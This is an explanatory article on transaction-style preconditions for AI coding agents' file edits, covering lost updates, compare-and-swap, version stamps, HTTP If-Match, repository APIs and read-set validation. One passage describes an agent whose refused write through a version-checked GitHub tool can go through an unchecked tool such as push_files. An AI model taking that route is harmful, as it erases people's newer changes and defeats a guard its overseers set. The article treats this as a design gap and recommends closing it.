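# Transaction-style preconditions on file edits by AI agents

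## How agents edit files and how databases protect a write

A transaction-style precondition on a file edit is a statement about the current state of the files that must be true for the edit to take effect, such as "schema.sql is still at version 3" or "the text to replace occurs exactly once". An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, and a coding agent's tools mostly read files, write files and run commands. Agents need preconditions because they base their edits on what they read earlier, and someone else may have changed the files since then. Database designers faced the same problem decades ago, and much of what they worked out also applies to files, though the overhead is not always the same.

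As an example, a small repository, the shared folder that holds a project's code, has three files. Each file has a version number that goes up by one whenever a write to that file takes effect. schema.sql, at version 3, lists the tables and columns of a database. migrate.py, at version 7, moves data into those tables and refers to the columns by name. tests.py, at version 4, checks that migrate.py works. Two agents, A and B, are working in the repository at the same time, and a person has the same files open in an editor. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attaches version counters of this kind to the files in a workspace shared by several agents.

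### The read-write cycle

The model accesses files only through the harness, an ordinary program that carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results as text. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Text editor tool* gives an example in which the model fixes a missing colon in a Python file. The model asks to view primes.py, and the harness returns all 33 lines, numbered. The model then sends the faulty line as the old text and the corrected line as the new text. The harness finds the old text in the file, replaces it with the new text and reports success. The page's sample code for the replacement opens the file again and keeps no record of what the earlier view returned.

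The 33 lines, meanwhile, stay in the model's context, the running text of instructions, tool calls and results from which the model produces each next step. Harnesses add to the end of the context and mostly leave the rest alone. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoAgent* that this lets the model reuse its earlier computation for the unchanged part, so each step takes less computation. However, the agent keeps treating an old value as current until it reads the file again or the harness notifies it of the change.

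An agent's own edits can also make its copy of a file stale. *CORVUS* (Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent reads a file, edits it, and then composes a second edit from the copy it read before the first. The second edit fails because the text it is meant to replace is gone. In the same work, 834 of the 3,207 file reads (26%) that the model Claude Sonnet 4 made on a set of programming tasks were of files it had already read. That figure does not measure staleness, since agents also re-read files when the earlier copy is far back in a long context, or to check that an edit went through.

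Zheng and colleagues' remedy is to keep file text out of the history and insert the current contents of every relevant file before each step. This removes old copies, and they did it to save tokens (the units of text that models process and users pay for). It only partly protects a write, because it shortens the time between reading a file and writing to it, but the file can still change while the model composes its step.

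### Whole files, strings and patches

Zheng and colleagues surveyed 14 coding agents in January 2026 and found that every one had tools for reading, writing and editing files. These tools change files in three ways.

- **A whole-file write** contains the complete new text, and the harness puts it in place of whatever is there. The Write tool in Claude Code, a coding agent, works this way, according to Anthropic's tool reference.
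- **An exact string replacement** contains an old passage and a new one, as in the repair of primes.py. Claude Code's Edit tool has this form.
- **A patch** contains a marked-up list of changes, a diff, with lines to remove, lines to add and some means of finding the place. In OpenAI's *Apply Patch*, the model produces an operation that creates, updates or deletes one file, and the developer's program applies it and reports back "completed" or "failed".

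One definition covers all three. For Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, an edit format is a pair of functions. Diff turns an old text C and a new text C′ into an edit, Patch applies an edit to a text, and together they must satisfy

Patch(C, Diff(C, C′)) = C′.

For a whole-file write, Diff returns C′. C appears twice in the equation, so the equation guarantees the right result only when the harness applies the edit to the same text from which the model composed it. If the file has since changed to D, a whole-file write still produces C′ and erases whatever was new in D, a problem known in databases as a lost update. A string replacement produces D with one passage changed if that passage still occurs exactly once, and fails otherwise.

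The outcome of a patch depends on how it locates the change. Some patches use an anchor, a few lines of surrounding text, and fail if the anchor matches nowhere or in several places. Others use line numbers. Patch programs normally compare the surrounding lines as well, but Cheng and colleagues switched that comparison off in their tests to tolerate malformed output. Without it, a patch that uses line numbers changes whatever text is now on those lines.

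Models are also bad at producing line numbers. Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each format in turn and averaged its success over five benchmarks. It solved 57% of tasks when it rewrote the whole text, 54% with anchored patches that included at least three lines of context, and 33% with standard line-numbered patches. The model is small compared with those that run current coding agents, so the size of the difference may not carry over. Rewriting the whole file was the most accurate method, but it is slow and expensive for long files and does the most harm when the copy in context is out of date. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose write tool can only create new files. Its designers had found that agents often overwrite content by accident when they reconstruct a file from memory.

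### What happens between the read and the write

*Position*, a 2026 conference paper on concurrency control for multi-agent systems, contrasts tool calls, which take milliseconds, with the model's reasoning before each call, which takes seconds to minutes. Nearly all of the time between a read and the write that follows it is therefore spent on reasoning. That time can also extend well beyond one step. Lyu and colleagues note that agents may run for hours or even days, and a file read at the start of such a run can affect a write near its end. A sample error message from *Orchestral AI* (2026), a framework for building agents, shows the last read at 14:27 and somebody else's change at 15:35. These times are illustrative, not measured, but they are plausible.

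Several kinds of writer can change a file during this gap. The person in the example repository may save migrate.py at any moment. Their editor may also run a formatter, a program that tidies spacing and line breaks, on every save. *Two Writers, One Working Tree* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that such tools assume all writes come from one editor. A formatter can also run as part of the agent's own harness. Claude Code lets users attach shell commands, called hooks, to fixed points in its operation, and Anthropic lists code formatting among their uses. If a hook reformats a file just after the agent writes it, the agent's copy no longer quite matches the file.

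Another agent can also change a file that an edit depends on. Suppose agent A has to add a step to migrate.py that fills the column "email", and agent B has to rename that column to "contact_email" wherever it occurs. A reads schema.sql at version 3 and migrate.py at version 7 and starts composing its edit. B searches the repository, finds "email" only in schema.sql, and renames it there, which takes schema.sql to version 4. A then writes version 8 of migrate.py, with a step that fills "email". The migration fails when somebody runs it, because that column no longer exists.

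Neither agent overwrote the other's text, and neither made a mistake given what it had read. *Position* describes a similar case, in which one agent renames a function while another writes code that imports it under the old name. Liu and colleagues conclude that any check on writing has to account for the other files that informed an edit as well as the file it changes.

### Transactions, locks and validation

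A database groups the reads and writes of one task into a transaction. *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (Kung and Robinson, 1981) defines a transaction as any sequence of accesses that preserves the data's integrity constraints, which are the conditions that must hold for the data to make sense. In the example, one constraint is that every column named in migrate.py exists in schema.sql. A's task and B's task each preserve that constraint when run alone, but interleaving them broke it.

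The usual standard for a correct interleaving is serializability, which Kung and Robinson call serial equivalence. Treat each task T as a function that takes one state of the data to another. A concurrent run of n tasks is serializable if some ordering π of the tasks gives

final state = Tπ(n)( … Tπ(2)(Tπ(1)(initial state)) … ).

A run is serializable if the tasks could have run one after another, in some order, with the same result. If A had finished first, B would have found "email" in migrate.py as well and renamed it in both files. If B had finished first, A would have read the new name and used it. The actual run matches neither outcome. Serializability is appealing because nobody has to write the constraints down. If every task preserves them when run alone, every serializable run preserves them too. But a language model can botch a task even when it runs alone, and serializability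 doesn't prevent that. Lyu and colleagues, who aim for serializable runs of several agents, therefore list success in isolation among their assumptions.

Locking is one way to get serializable runs. A transaction takes a shared lock on whatever it reads and an exclusive lock on whatever it writes, and holds them until it commits, which is when its changes take effect. If A had locked schema.sql, B's rename would have had to wait. Kung and Robinson list several disadvantages of locking, including overhead and the risk of deadlock, in which transactions wait for each other forever. Their main objection is that locking may be necessary only in the worst case. For example, if there are n equally popular items and two processes that each touch one item at a time, a lock is needed only about once in n transactions.

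Agents make the waiting worse because they are slow. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes an experiment at Cursor, a maker of coding tools, in which agents claimed tasks through a shared file protected by a lock. Twenty agents slowed to the effective throughput of two or three. Some of the trouble came from agents forgetting to release the lock or updating the file without taking it. Having the harness operate the lock would have prevented those errors, but Lin reports that locking was a bottleneck even when it worked.

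Kung and Robinson's alternative is optimistic concurrency control, in which a transaction goes through up to three phases.

1. In the read phase it reads freely and makes its changes on private copies. The system records its read set (what it read) and its write set (what it would change).
2. In the validation phase the system checks that those changes are safe. In the simplest version, no transaction that has committed since this one began may have written anything in its read set.
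3. In the write phase the private copies become the shared data.

If validation fails, the transaction skips the write phase and starts again. In the example, A's read set is schema.sql and migrate.py, and B has since committed a write to schema.sql, so validation fails. A's edit does not take effect, and A reads the new schema before trying again. A harness can run the same test by requiring, as a precondition on A's write, that schema.sql still be at version 3 and migrate.py at version 7. Lin's team switched to a rule of this type, under which a write fails if the state has changed since the agent last read it, and found it simpler and more robust than the locks.

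The optimistic method assumes that conflicts are rare and that starting again takes little work. Kung and Robinson worried about transactions with very long read phases, because their system could keep only a limited number of past write sets, and a transaction that outlasted them would fail validation. They assumed that such transactions would be very rare, but an agent working on a long task is one. Version counters remove the need to keep past write sets, since the check only compares two numbers, but a transaction that fails validation must still start again. On ten workloads chosen to produce conflicts, Lyu and colleagues found that locking ran only 1.04 times as fast as doing the tasks one after another. The optimistic method ran at 0.93 times the speed of that baseline, because each failed validation threw away all of an agent's work.

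Ordinary repositories probably see fewer conflicts than those workloads. The loss also depends on how much work counts as one transaction. *Orchestral AI* rejects a single edit, and the agent re-reads the file and tries again with the rest of its work intact. This wastes far less work than a restart, but the agent's earlier edits in the same task have already taken effect when a later one fails.

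### Instructions and guards

A rule such as "do not write to a file that has changed since you read it" can be an instruction or a guard. An instruction is a sentence in the prompt, and it works only if the model follows it. A guard is code on the write path that checks the precondition and rejects the write if the precondition is false.

Claude Code's agent teams, in which several agents share one working copy, rely on instructions. Anthropic advises users to give each agent a different set of files, and the agents learn of this division through their prompts. *Orchestral AI* describes a framework that uses a guard. It stores a hash of each file's contents, a short value computed from the text, when the agent reads the file, and rejects the edit if the file has since changed. Claude Code users can add their own guards with hooks, which run at set points whether or not the model calls for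 them.

Where a rule is enforced doesn't determine whether it is the right rule. In the example, A wrote only to migrate.py and B only to schema.sql, so a guard that enforced this division of files would have let both writes through.

The person in the repository uses an editor that saves straight to disk, outside the harness, so neither the prompt nor the guard applies to it. The guard can refuse A's edit if the person has just saved migrate.py, but it can't stop the person from saving over an edit A has just made.

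## Version stamps and the lost update

In a lost update, a write based on an old copy of a file erases somebody else's newer change. Suppose an agent reads migrate.py at version 7 to add a progress message. While the agent composes the new text, a person corrects a date format in the same file and saves it, which creates version 8. The agent then sends a whole-file write containing the text of version 7 plus the progress message, and the harness stores it as version 9. Version 9 has the progress message but also the old, wrong date format.

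Nobody sees an error, because the harness detects no problem with the write. The run isn't serializable, because if the tasks had run one after the other, in either order, the second would have started from the first's result and both changes would have survived. If the person had committed version 8 to Git, the next diff would show the date fix among the removed lines, and a careful reviewer might notice. If the person had only saved the file, the fix may now exist only in their editor's undo history.

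### Compare-and-swap

The usual defence is compare-and-swap, one indivisible step that writes a new value only if the current value is the expected one. The step doesn't have to compare full texts. It can compare version stamps, which are values that each identify one state of a file. In pseudocode:

```
compare_and_swap(path, expected, new_text):
    do as one indivisible step:
        current = stamp(path)
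        if current != expected:
            return "refused"
        write(path, new_text)
        return "done", stamp(path)
```

With this rule in the harness, the example goes differently.

1. The agent asks to read migrate.py. The harness returns the text and records its stamp, 7.
2. The person saves the date fix, and the stamp becomes 8.
3. The agent asks to write its new text. The harness calls compare_and_swap with 7 as the expected stamp.
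4. The function finds that the current stamp is 8, returns "refused" and never reaches the line that writes.

Version 8 stays in place, and the agent has to read it before trying again. This check is Kung and Robinson's validation phase with a read set of one file. The comparison and the write have to be a single indivisible step, because a save that lands between them would still be lost.

The same rule covers new files and deletions. For a new file, the expected stamp is "absent", so if two agents both try to create helpers.py, the harness refuses the slower one. For a deletion, the harness removes the file only if the stamps match.

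The stamp must belong to the text sent to the model. If the harness reads version 7, the person saves version 8, and the harness then looks up the stamp, it records 8 next to the text of version 7, so the guard will later accept the stale write. Looking up the stamp before reading the text is safer, since the worst outcome is then an unnecessary refusal. Computing a hash from the same bytes that go to the model avoids the problem.

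After each successful write, the harness has to replace its stored stamp with the new one, or the agent's first edit to a file will cause its second to fail. That is why the function returns a stamp along with "done". If a formatter then reformats the file, the harness should keep the stamp from before the reformatting. The agent's next edit will fail and it will have to read the file again, as it should, because its copy is out of date.

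### Kinds of stamp

A counter, like the version numbers in the example, never repeats, but some program has to increment it. Liu and colleagues can use counters because their workspace maintains them. In an ordinary folder, a counter kept by the harness doesn't increase when the person saves a file in their editor. It would still be at 7 after the date fix, so the guard would let the agent erase the fix.

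A modification time doesn't have this weakness, because the operating system normally updates it no matter which program writes the file. The harness can also look it up without opening the file.

A content hash also reflects every writer's changes, since the harness computes it from whatever is in the file. Two different texts could have the same hash, but with a good hash function this practically never happens by accident. The harness has to read the whole file to compute the hash, but for source code this takes a tiny fraction of the time the model spends composing an edit.

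A Git blob identifier is a content hash with a small twist. A blob is the object in which Git stores the contents of one file, and GitHub describes its identifier as the file's SHA-1 hash, SHA-1 being a widely used hash function. It isn't a plain SHA-1 hash of the file, though, because Git puts a short header in front of the content before hashing:

identifier = SHA-1("blob " + length in bytes + zero byte + content)

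A harness that hashes only the file's contents gets a different value from the blob identifier. A service that requires blob identifiers would reject every update sent with that value.

The kinds of stamp differ most in three awkward cases. The table shows what a guard does in each, assuming the counter increases with every save.

| Stamp | Second save within one clock tick | File saved again with no change | Content changed, then changed back |
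|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Modification time | may allow | refuses | refuses |
| Content hash | refuses | allows | allows |
| Git blob identifier | refuses | allows | allows |

The first case is the dangerous one. Suppose modification times have a resolution of one second. The person saves migrate.py at 10:00:05.2, the harness reads it at 10:00:05.4, and the person saves another change at 10:00:05.8. Both saves are recorded as 10:00:05, so the guard detects no change and the agent's write erases the second save. Most current file systems store much finer times, so this is rare when a person is typing, but it is more plausible when one program writes a file and another reformats it a few milliseconds later.

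When a program saves a file without changing its contents, a counter or modification time still changes, so the agent's next write is refused even though it would have been safe. This is a benign block, and it makes the agent re-read a file it already knows. A content hash avoids the problem because it changes only when the contents do.

Content often changes and then changes back when somebody switches to another Git branch and returns. Git rewrites the files that differ between the branches, so each ends up with its old text and a new modification time. A hash check allows the agent's write, which is right as far as lost updates go, because the write erases only text that the model has read. It can be wrong for a file whose history matters. In a shared task list, an entry may go from "free" to "taken" and back to "free" because another agent tried the task and gave up. That may matter to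 an agent that read the list at the start, but a hash check can't detect it.

For a local folder that people and other programs also write to, a content hash looks like the best default. It catches every change to the text and doesn't cause edits to be rejected when the file is unchanged. A counter is better where one program handles all the writes and the file's history matters.

### Conditional requests in HTTP

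HTTP offers compare-and-swap through conditional requests. The current standard, RFC 9110, was published in June 2022 and replaced nine older documents, including RFC 7232 on conditional requests (RFC Editor, 2022).

When a server sends a file, it can attach an entity tag, a short quoted string that identifies the version. A client that wants to protect its write sends the tag back in a header named If-Match:

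```
PUT /migrate.py
If-Match: "7"
```

If the current tag is "8", a server that supports the header must not carry out the write. It normally answers with status 412, "Precondition Failed". The header "If-None-Match: *" protects file creation by allowing the write only if the file does not exist yet.

A server can build its entity tags from a revision number, a hash or a precise timestamp, and clients have to treat the result as an opaque string. A tool that holds a file's Git blob identifier therefore can't assume that it will match the server's entity tag for that file.

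Weak tags, marked with the prefix W/, may stay the same when the content changes in ways the server treats as minor. If-Match never accepts a weak tag, even when the client's and server's tags are identical, because the check is meant to catch any change.

A client that has no tag can send a date in the If-Unmodified-Since header. HTTP dates have a resolution of one second, so the clock-tick problem applies. The standard treats a modification date as weak unless there is good reason to trust it, for example because the server knows that the file didn't change twice during that second. A harness that uses modification times could similarly distrust any stamp less than one tick old when it reads the file.

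Another weakness of If-Unmodified-Since is that it accepts any file whose modification date is no later than the date the client sent. Suppose somebody restores an old copy of migrate.py from a backup, and the copy keeps its old date. The content has changed, but the date is earlier than the one the client sent, so the write goes through. A guard that uses modification times should therefore require the two times to be equal.

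HTTP also allows an exception that could cause trouble for agents. If a precondition fails but the requested change appears to be in place already, the server may report success. This helps a client that lost the reply to its first request and sent it again. But suppose two agents both read a task list in which task 4 is free, and both write back the same text with task 4 marked as taken. The first write takes effect. The second fails its precondition, but the file already contains the same text, so the server may report success and both agents start on task 4. The standard warns about this kind of collision and advises servers to reject any change to such files when the precondition fails.

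All of this depends on clients sending a precondition. A server can require one by rejecting writes that lack it with status 428, "Precondition Required". *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) introduced this status mainly to prevent lost updates, and RFC 9110 did not replace that document. A 428 response should explain how to resubmit the request, and the document's sample response suggests using If-Match. A clear explanation is especially useful for an agent, because the model reads it and can act on it.

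Status 428 is optional, and Nottingham and Fielding warn that clients can't rely on it to prevent lost updates. Support for If-Match is optional too. Thomson (2025) confirmed on the HTTP working group's mailing list that the standard's "MUST" applies only to servers that choose to handle the header, so a server without support may ignore If-Match and carry out the write. Anyone who connects an agent to an HTTP interface should test it by sending a deliberately wrong tag for a scratch file and checking whether the server refuses the write.

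An entity tag also identifies only one representation of a resource, such as its compressed form, so another representation of the same content can have a different tag. The IETF draft *Semantic Validators for HTTP* proposes a separate tag for the underlying state, so that a client can read one form and safely write another. Agents have a similar problem. The harness often shows the model a file with line numbers added, and a hash of that numbered text would never match a hash of the file on disk, so the stamp has to come from the file itself.

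### File-writing interfaces for agents

Agents can also change files through web services that host repositories, and some of these services require a stamp. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for repository contents* describes a call that creates or replaces one file. To replace or delete a file, the caller must supply the blob identifier of its current version. The call that reads a file returns this identifier with the content, and a successful write returns the new one. A write without the identifier can only create a file, so omitting it works like an expected stamp of "absent".

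This is compare-and-swap on one file, but the service is stricter than the stamps require. GitHub warns that calls to write and delete files conflict if a program sends them in parallel, and tells developers to send them one at a time. This is probably because every such call adds a Git commit to a branch, so two calls can collide even when they concern different files. The check also covers only what is on GitHub's servers. If the person has saved version 8 on their own machine but hasn't uploaded it, the service still has version 7 and accepts the agent's write. When the person tries to upload version 8, Git makes them reconcile it with the agent's changes.

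Agents usually reach this service through a layer of tools, and not all of those tools support the version check. In version 1.4.0 of GitHub's tool server for agents, from June 2026, create_or_update_file requires the blob identifier if the file already exists (GitHub, 2026). But push_files, which takes a list of paths and full texts, has no field for an identifier, and neither does delete_file. Calls to these two tools don't show which version the agent had read, so the server can't compare it with the current one.

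In the running example, an agent that sends its new migrate.py through create_or_update_file with the identifier of version 7 gets a refusal. If it sends the same text through push_files, the call contains nothing that would reveal the person's change. A model that has just seen one tool fail may well try another that does nearly the same job, even with no intent to evade the check. People who configure the server can close this route by not enabling push_files.

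The agent must also be able to obtain the required stamp. In July 2025, after an agent tried to update a file without supplying the identifier, LuluBeatson (2025) changed the field's description in GitHub's tool server to say that it is required for existing files. The change also related to a plan to let the agent get the identifier from the tool that reads files. The old description had made the agent's call fail, but it hadn't put any file at risk because the service requires the identifier.

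A more serious mistake is to fetch the expected stamp at the time of the write, because it protects an edit only if it dates from the read. Glean's *Create or update file contents* documents a similar action for agents on the workplace AI platform Glean. The identifier field is optional, and its value is "auto-fetched if omitted". If the agent read version 7, and the person's fix has since produced version 8 on the server, an agent that writes without an identifier triggers a lookup. The connector fetches the identifier for version 8 and sends it with text based on version 7. GitHub compares version 8 with version 8 and accepts the write. The check can fail only if somebody changes the file between the lookup and the write.

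GitLab, another host for repositories, makes the stamp optional. In *How to update a file with API using SHA*, a user on GitLab's forum was surprised that the service accepted an update without any identifier, then found that one can be supplied in a field named last_commit_id. The field identifies a Git commit, so unlike a content hash it can reveal that a file has changed and changed back. The user still complained that a successful update didn't return the new identifier, so the next edit needed an extra request, and that a conflict produced the general error 400 rather than the more specific 409. The general error is a problem for agents too, because it gives the model little reason to suspect that the file has changed.

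### Stamps held by the harness

In the GitHub interfaces, the caller has to pass the stamp. The harness can instead keep the stamp, so the model never has to copy it. *Orchestral AI*, from January 2026, describes a simple version of this with two checks in the file-editing tool.

The first check requires the agent to have read the file. The framework records which files the agent has read in the current conversation. If the agent tries to edit any other file, the tool returns the error "File Not Read" with an instruction to read the file and copy the exact text it wants to change. This stops the agent from editing a file based on a guess about its contents.

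The second check compares hashes. If the person has saved version 8 since the agent read version 7, the hashes differ, and the tool returns "File Modified Since Read" with an instruction for the model to read the file again. The paper calls this a warning, but it works as a guard, because the sample output is an error and the edit has to be retried. The hashes differ whether the person, a formatter or a second agent changed the file.

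Neither check needs anything in the prompt. *Orchestral AI* separates the parameters that the model fills in from internal state that the model can't see, and the record of what the agent has read is kept in metadata outside the model's control. A model therefore can't supply a wrong stamp or forget to supply one.

The checks still have gaps. The read tool can return a range of lines, but the first check works on whole files, so an agent that has seen ten lines of migrate.py has apparently met the requirement for the whole file. The paper describes both checks for the edit tool only. For the separate tool that writes whole files, it lists automatic backups and directory creation. This gap is odd, because a whole-file write can erase a change anywhere in the file. A backup lets the person recover version 8 after the agent overwrites it, but only if they realise that something is missing. The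 framework's shell tool can also write files without going through the edit tool.

Closing those gaps would not prevent the failure with the renamed column. Agent B's rename changed only schema.sql, so when agent A submits its edit to migrate.py, the expected and current stamps are both 7 and the guard accepts the edit. Any of the four kinds of stamp would also match. A stamp on migrate.py can reveal only changes to that file, but A's edit also depended on schema.sql.

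## Read sets: the files on which an edit relied

Suppose agent A has to add a test to tests.py. The test fills the "email" column, so A reads schema.sql, at version 3, to get the column names right. It also reads tests.py, at version 4. While A writes the test, agent B renames the column to "contact_email", which moves schema.sql to version 4. When A submits its edit, a compare-and-swap on tests.py succeeds because that file is still at version 4. The new test will fail because the "email" column no longer exists.

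Liu and colleagues call this a stale dependency, meaning that a file the agent read but isn't writing to has since changed. They distinguish it from a direct conflict, in which the target file has changed. Stale dependencies are probably common when agents share a programming job. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues had a manager agent divide work among up to four others. Although 91% of the tasks concerned a single file, half of all tasks showed signs of depending on other work. The researchers inferred these rough figures from the task descriptions and the manager's reviews.

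### Checking everything the agent read

Liu and colleagues' system, STORM, extends the check to the agent's whole read set. Let S be that read set, recorded as pairs (g, v), where g is a file and v is the version of it that the agent saw. A write is valid only if

for every (g, v) in S: current version of g = v.

In the example, S contains (schema.sql, 3) and (tests.py, 4). The current version of schema.sql is 4, so STORM refuses the write.

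If the check passes, every file the agent read has the same text as when the agent read it, so the agent could have read them all at the moment of the write and composed the same edit. A task with a single write is then equivalent to one that ran entirely at that moment, with nobody else's changes in between, as serializability requires. This argument doesn't apply to a task with several writes. If A also had to edit migrate.py, that edit might take effect before B's rename, and STORM would refuse only the later edit to tests.py.

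The mechanism works as follows.

1. Every file has a counter that starts at 1. When an agent reads a file, STORM returns the text with the counter and records the pair in the agent's read set.
2. When the agent writes, it states which version of the target file it expects. STORM also compares the full read set with the current versions.
3. If everything matches, STORM stores the new text and raises the target's counter by one, as one indivisible step.
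4. If anything differs, STORM refuses the write. It returns the current text of the target file and a list of stale dependencies with their old and new versions. If the target itself has changed, it adds a diff of the changes since the agent last read it.

In the example, the refusal contains the text of tests.py and a note that schema.sql went from version 3 to version 4. Agent A still has to open schema.sql to find the new column name. A harness that works this way should therefore keep version 3 in A's read set until A has received the new text of schema.sql. If the refusal updated the entry to version 4, A could send the same faulty test again and pass the check.

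After a refusal, STORM also gives the agent a short reservation, similar to a lock, on the target file. Without one, two agents editing the same file could keep invalidating each other's copies. The reservation covers only the target, so B could change schema.sql again while A corrects its test, and A would get a second refusal.

### What a language model has read

The rule protects an edit only if the read set is complete. A database carries out every read itself, so it can record them all. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) locates a language model's read set in its context window and proposes recording the task's inputs and everything the agent observes through tool calls. This is the cautious choice, since the harness can't tell which parts of the context influenced an edit. It covers much more than calls to the file-reading tool.

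An agent can rely on what a search did not find. Suppose B searches the repository for "email" and finds it only in schema.sql. A then edits migrate.py, adding a step that uses "email", and the file goes from version 7 to version 8. When B renames the column in schema.sql, it relies on migrate.py not containing "email". But if the harness recorded only the file with a match, B's read set is still current, so the rename goes through and leaves the old name in migrate.py.

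Mraz and colleagues suggest treating searches like predicate reads, which are database reads that return all records meeting some condition. A harness could do this by adding every searched file to the read set, but then any change to any of them would block B's write. It could instead store the search with its result, run it again before the write, and block the write only if the result differs. This also catches a matching file created after the search, which is known in databases as a phantom.

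A harness needs a rule for how much of a file an agent must see before the file counts as read. Claude Code requires an agent to read a file before editing it. In June 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that running grep, a command that prints matching lines, counts as reading a file if grep searches only that file. The model may have seen a single line, which is enough to replace that line but a poor basis for rewriting the file.

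If an agent reads lines 1 to 40 of a long schema.sql and somebody then edits line 300, a harness that stamps the whole file will refuse the agent's write. A hash of the 40 lines would allow the write, but the harness would have to find those lines again after somebody inserts text above them. Liu and colleagues mention these shifting positions as a drawback of tracking anything smaller than a file.

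Shell commands are harder to handle because a command that runs the tests may open hundreds of files, while the model sees only "12 passed". *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves time by predicting an agent's next tool calls and running them early in private copies of the workspace. The system may use an early result only if nothing the command read has changed since, so it runs each command under a tracing program that records every file the command opens and every failed lookup. Failed lookups matter because a program that finds no settings file may use its defaults, and would behave differently if somebody created the file later.

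Some dependencies aren't files. A test may contact a server that is still running code it loaded an hour ago, so TomasuLLM also records which version the server has loaded. When the trace can't cover a call, the system runs the call in its normal turn. Yu and colleagues planted 20 hidden dependencies of seven kinds, and the system never accepted a stale result. Recording took between 0.1 and 1 second per call and checking took up to 2 seconds, which is short compared with a model's reasoning time.

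A sub-agent, an agent that another agent starts for part of its task, can hide a dependency. Suppose agent A sends a sub-agent to study the schema and gets back "customers have a name and an email". A never opened schema.sql, so the file isn't in a log of A's reads. The sub-agent did open it but wrote nothing, so a check that runs only on writes misses what it read. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (2026) documents a failure of this type in 3 of 100 sessions. One agent wrote a ticket twice, while a second agent read the first version and passed its decision to others. The second agent had written nothing, so the runtime never checked its read set.

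The harness can close this gap by adding the sub-agent's read set to A's when it delivers the summary, recording the versions the sub-agent saw. If A had already read an older version of one of those files, the older entry should stay, because A still has the old text in its context. The drawback is that A's read set can become large, since people often use sub-agents to read widely and report briefly. A three-sentence summary could add 60 files.

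Knowledge from earlier sessions has the same problem over a longer period. A note from last week may contain the column name "email" but not record which version of schema.sql it came from. Anthropic added modification times to Claude Code's memory files to help the model judge which notes are stale. But a modification time shows when the note last changed, and schema.sql may have changed since. The model also still has to decide whether to trust the note. A harness could store each note's read set with the note and compare versions when it loads the note. Mraz and colleagues propose this test for reusing earlier results in general, treating a result as valid as long as nothing in its read set has changed. What a model learned in training, such as the interface of a popular library, has no recorded version to compare.

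Finally, an edit can depend on something the agent never looked at. Mraz and colleagues describe a plan for updating Django, a framework for building websites. One agent removes an attribute from a central class. A second agent starts after the first has finished and works on code that uses this attribute in a debugging path. The second agent's reads are all up to date, so a version check would pass, and the problem appears only when the test suite runs.

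### Declared and logged read sets

*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) argues that each action by an agent should come with a declaration of its read set, its write set, its assumptions and the versions it depends on. The declared read set can be much narrower than a log of reads. An agent that opened 40 files could state that its edit relied on two of them. It could also state assumptions that no log of reads contains, such as "no other program uses this column".

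A model's declaration of the files it relied on can be wrong, and the guard never checks a file that the model leaves out. Khan (2026), in *S-Bus*, asked agents to list the shared documents they had used at each step, then had a sample of 400 items judged. A second language model judged that 32% of the listed documents had not been used, and a human judge put the figure at 49%. Over-listing only causes unnecessary refusals, but omissions are more dangerous, and these percentages don't measure them.

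Lyu and colleagues move the declaration from the model to the tool's builder. Each tool has parameters that name the objects it reads and writes, so the software between agent and system can take the read set from the call itself, and the model can't leave anything out. However, the builder has to foresee everything the tool touches, which is impossible for a tool that runs arbitrary shell commands. *Cordon* (2026), a transaction layer for agents' tool calls, either rejects a call whose resources can't be described or records it as a violation. It adds a read to the transaction only once a later operation derives something from it. This keeps the read set small, but when the derivation happens inside the model's reasoning, the harness can't observe it directly.

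Declaring dependencies before the work starts also lets an orchestrator, the program that hands out tasks, avoid conflicts altogether. Mraz and colleagues tested this on the Django job. Running tasks in parallel according to the original plan took about 40% less time than running them one by one, but produced broken code. They then gave the failed plan back to the planning model to find the missing dependencies. The revised plan succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as running the tasks one by one. The model found those dependencies only after a failed run, which suggests that planners can't be relied on to list them in advance.

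With a log of the files an agent reads, nobody has to predict which ones an edit will rely on. The framework in *Orchestral AI* already stores the hashes needed for a read-set check. To perform one, it would compare all of them before an edit, not only the target file's.

### The delivery log in S-Bus

S-Bus is a server through which agents share documents over HTTP. Whenever an agent fetches a document, the server records its name and version in that agent's delivery log, so the agent doesn't have to declare what it read and needs no special code. When the agent sends a write, the server takes a lock and compares every document in the log, other than the one being written, with its current version. If any has changed, the server returns status 409 (Conflict). Otherwise it checks the version of the target document, stores the new text and releases the lock. Khan accepts that this can be described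 as HTTP's entity tags plus a log, which extends the check from one document to many.

In one experiment, four agents designed a data pipeline together. Each agent owned one document, covering ingestion, transformation, storage or monitoring, and read all four. Khan ran 80 trials across eight subject areas, half with the check and half without, and counted a commit as divergent if it took effect even though a document had changed since the agent read it. There were 0 divergent commits in 638 with the check and 590 in 639 (92%) without it.

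The zero confirms that the code works as designed, since the check exists to refuse exactly these writes. The 92% is more informative, because it shows how quickly agents' copies go stale when they all write at once to documents that depend on each other. Khan attributes the rate to this set-up and not to the subject matter, so it shouldn't be taken as typical of ordinary repositories. The protection also led to a lot of repeated work, since the server refused about 14 to 16 writes per trial, nearly one for every write it accepted.

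A second experiment measured how much the log captures. Khan counted 128,622 uses of shared documents by agents working on programming tasks. The agent had fetched the document in the same step in only 26.1% of these uses, and in the rest it relied on text already in its conversation. A harness that empties the read set after each step would miss most of these dependencies.

S-Bus keeps the log for the whole session. In a further test, the log contained 99.8% of the documents that agents reported using. 44.3% came from the same step and most of the others from earlier ones. Khan lowers the estimate to below 70% because agents over-list, but that correction looks mistaken, because a log that contains nearly everything on the agents' lists also contains nearly all of the listed documents that they really used. The figure doesn't cover documents that agents used without reporting them. Since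 agents also use documents from earlier steps, an entry should stay in the read set as long as its text stays in the model's context.

Catching stale reads didn't clearly improve the agents' work. In 600 trials where each agent had its own document, a language model acting as judge rated every result coherent, with and without the check. Because every result got the top rating, the trials don't show whether the stale reads were harmless or the judge was too lenient.

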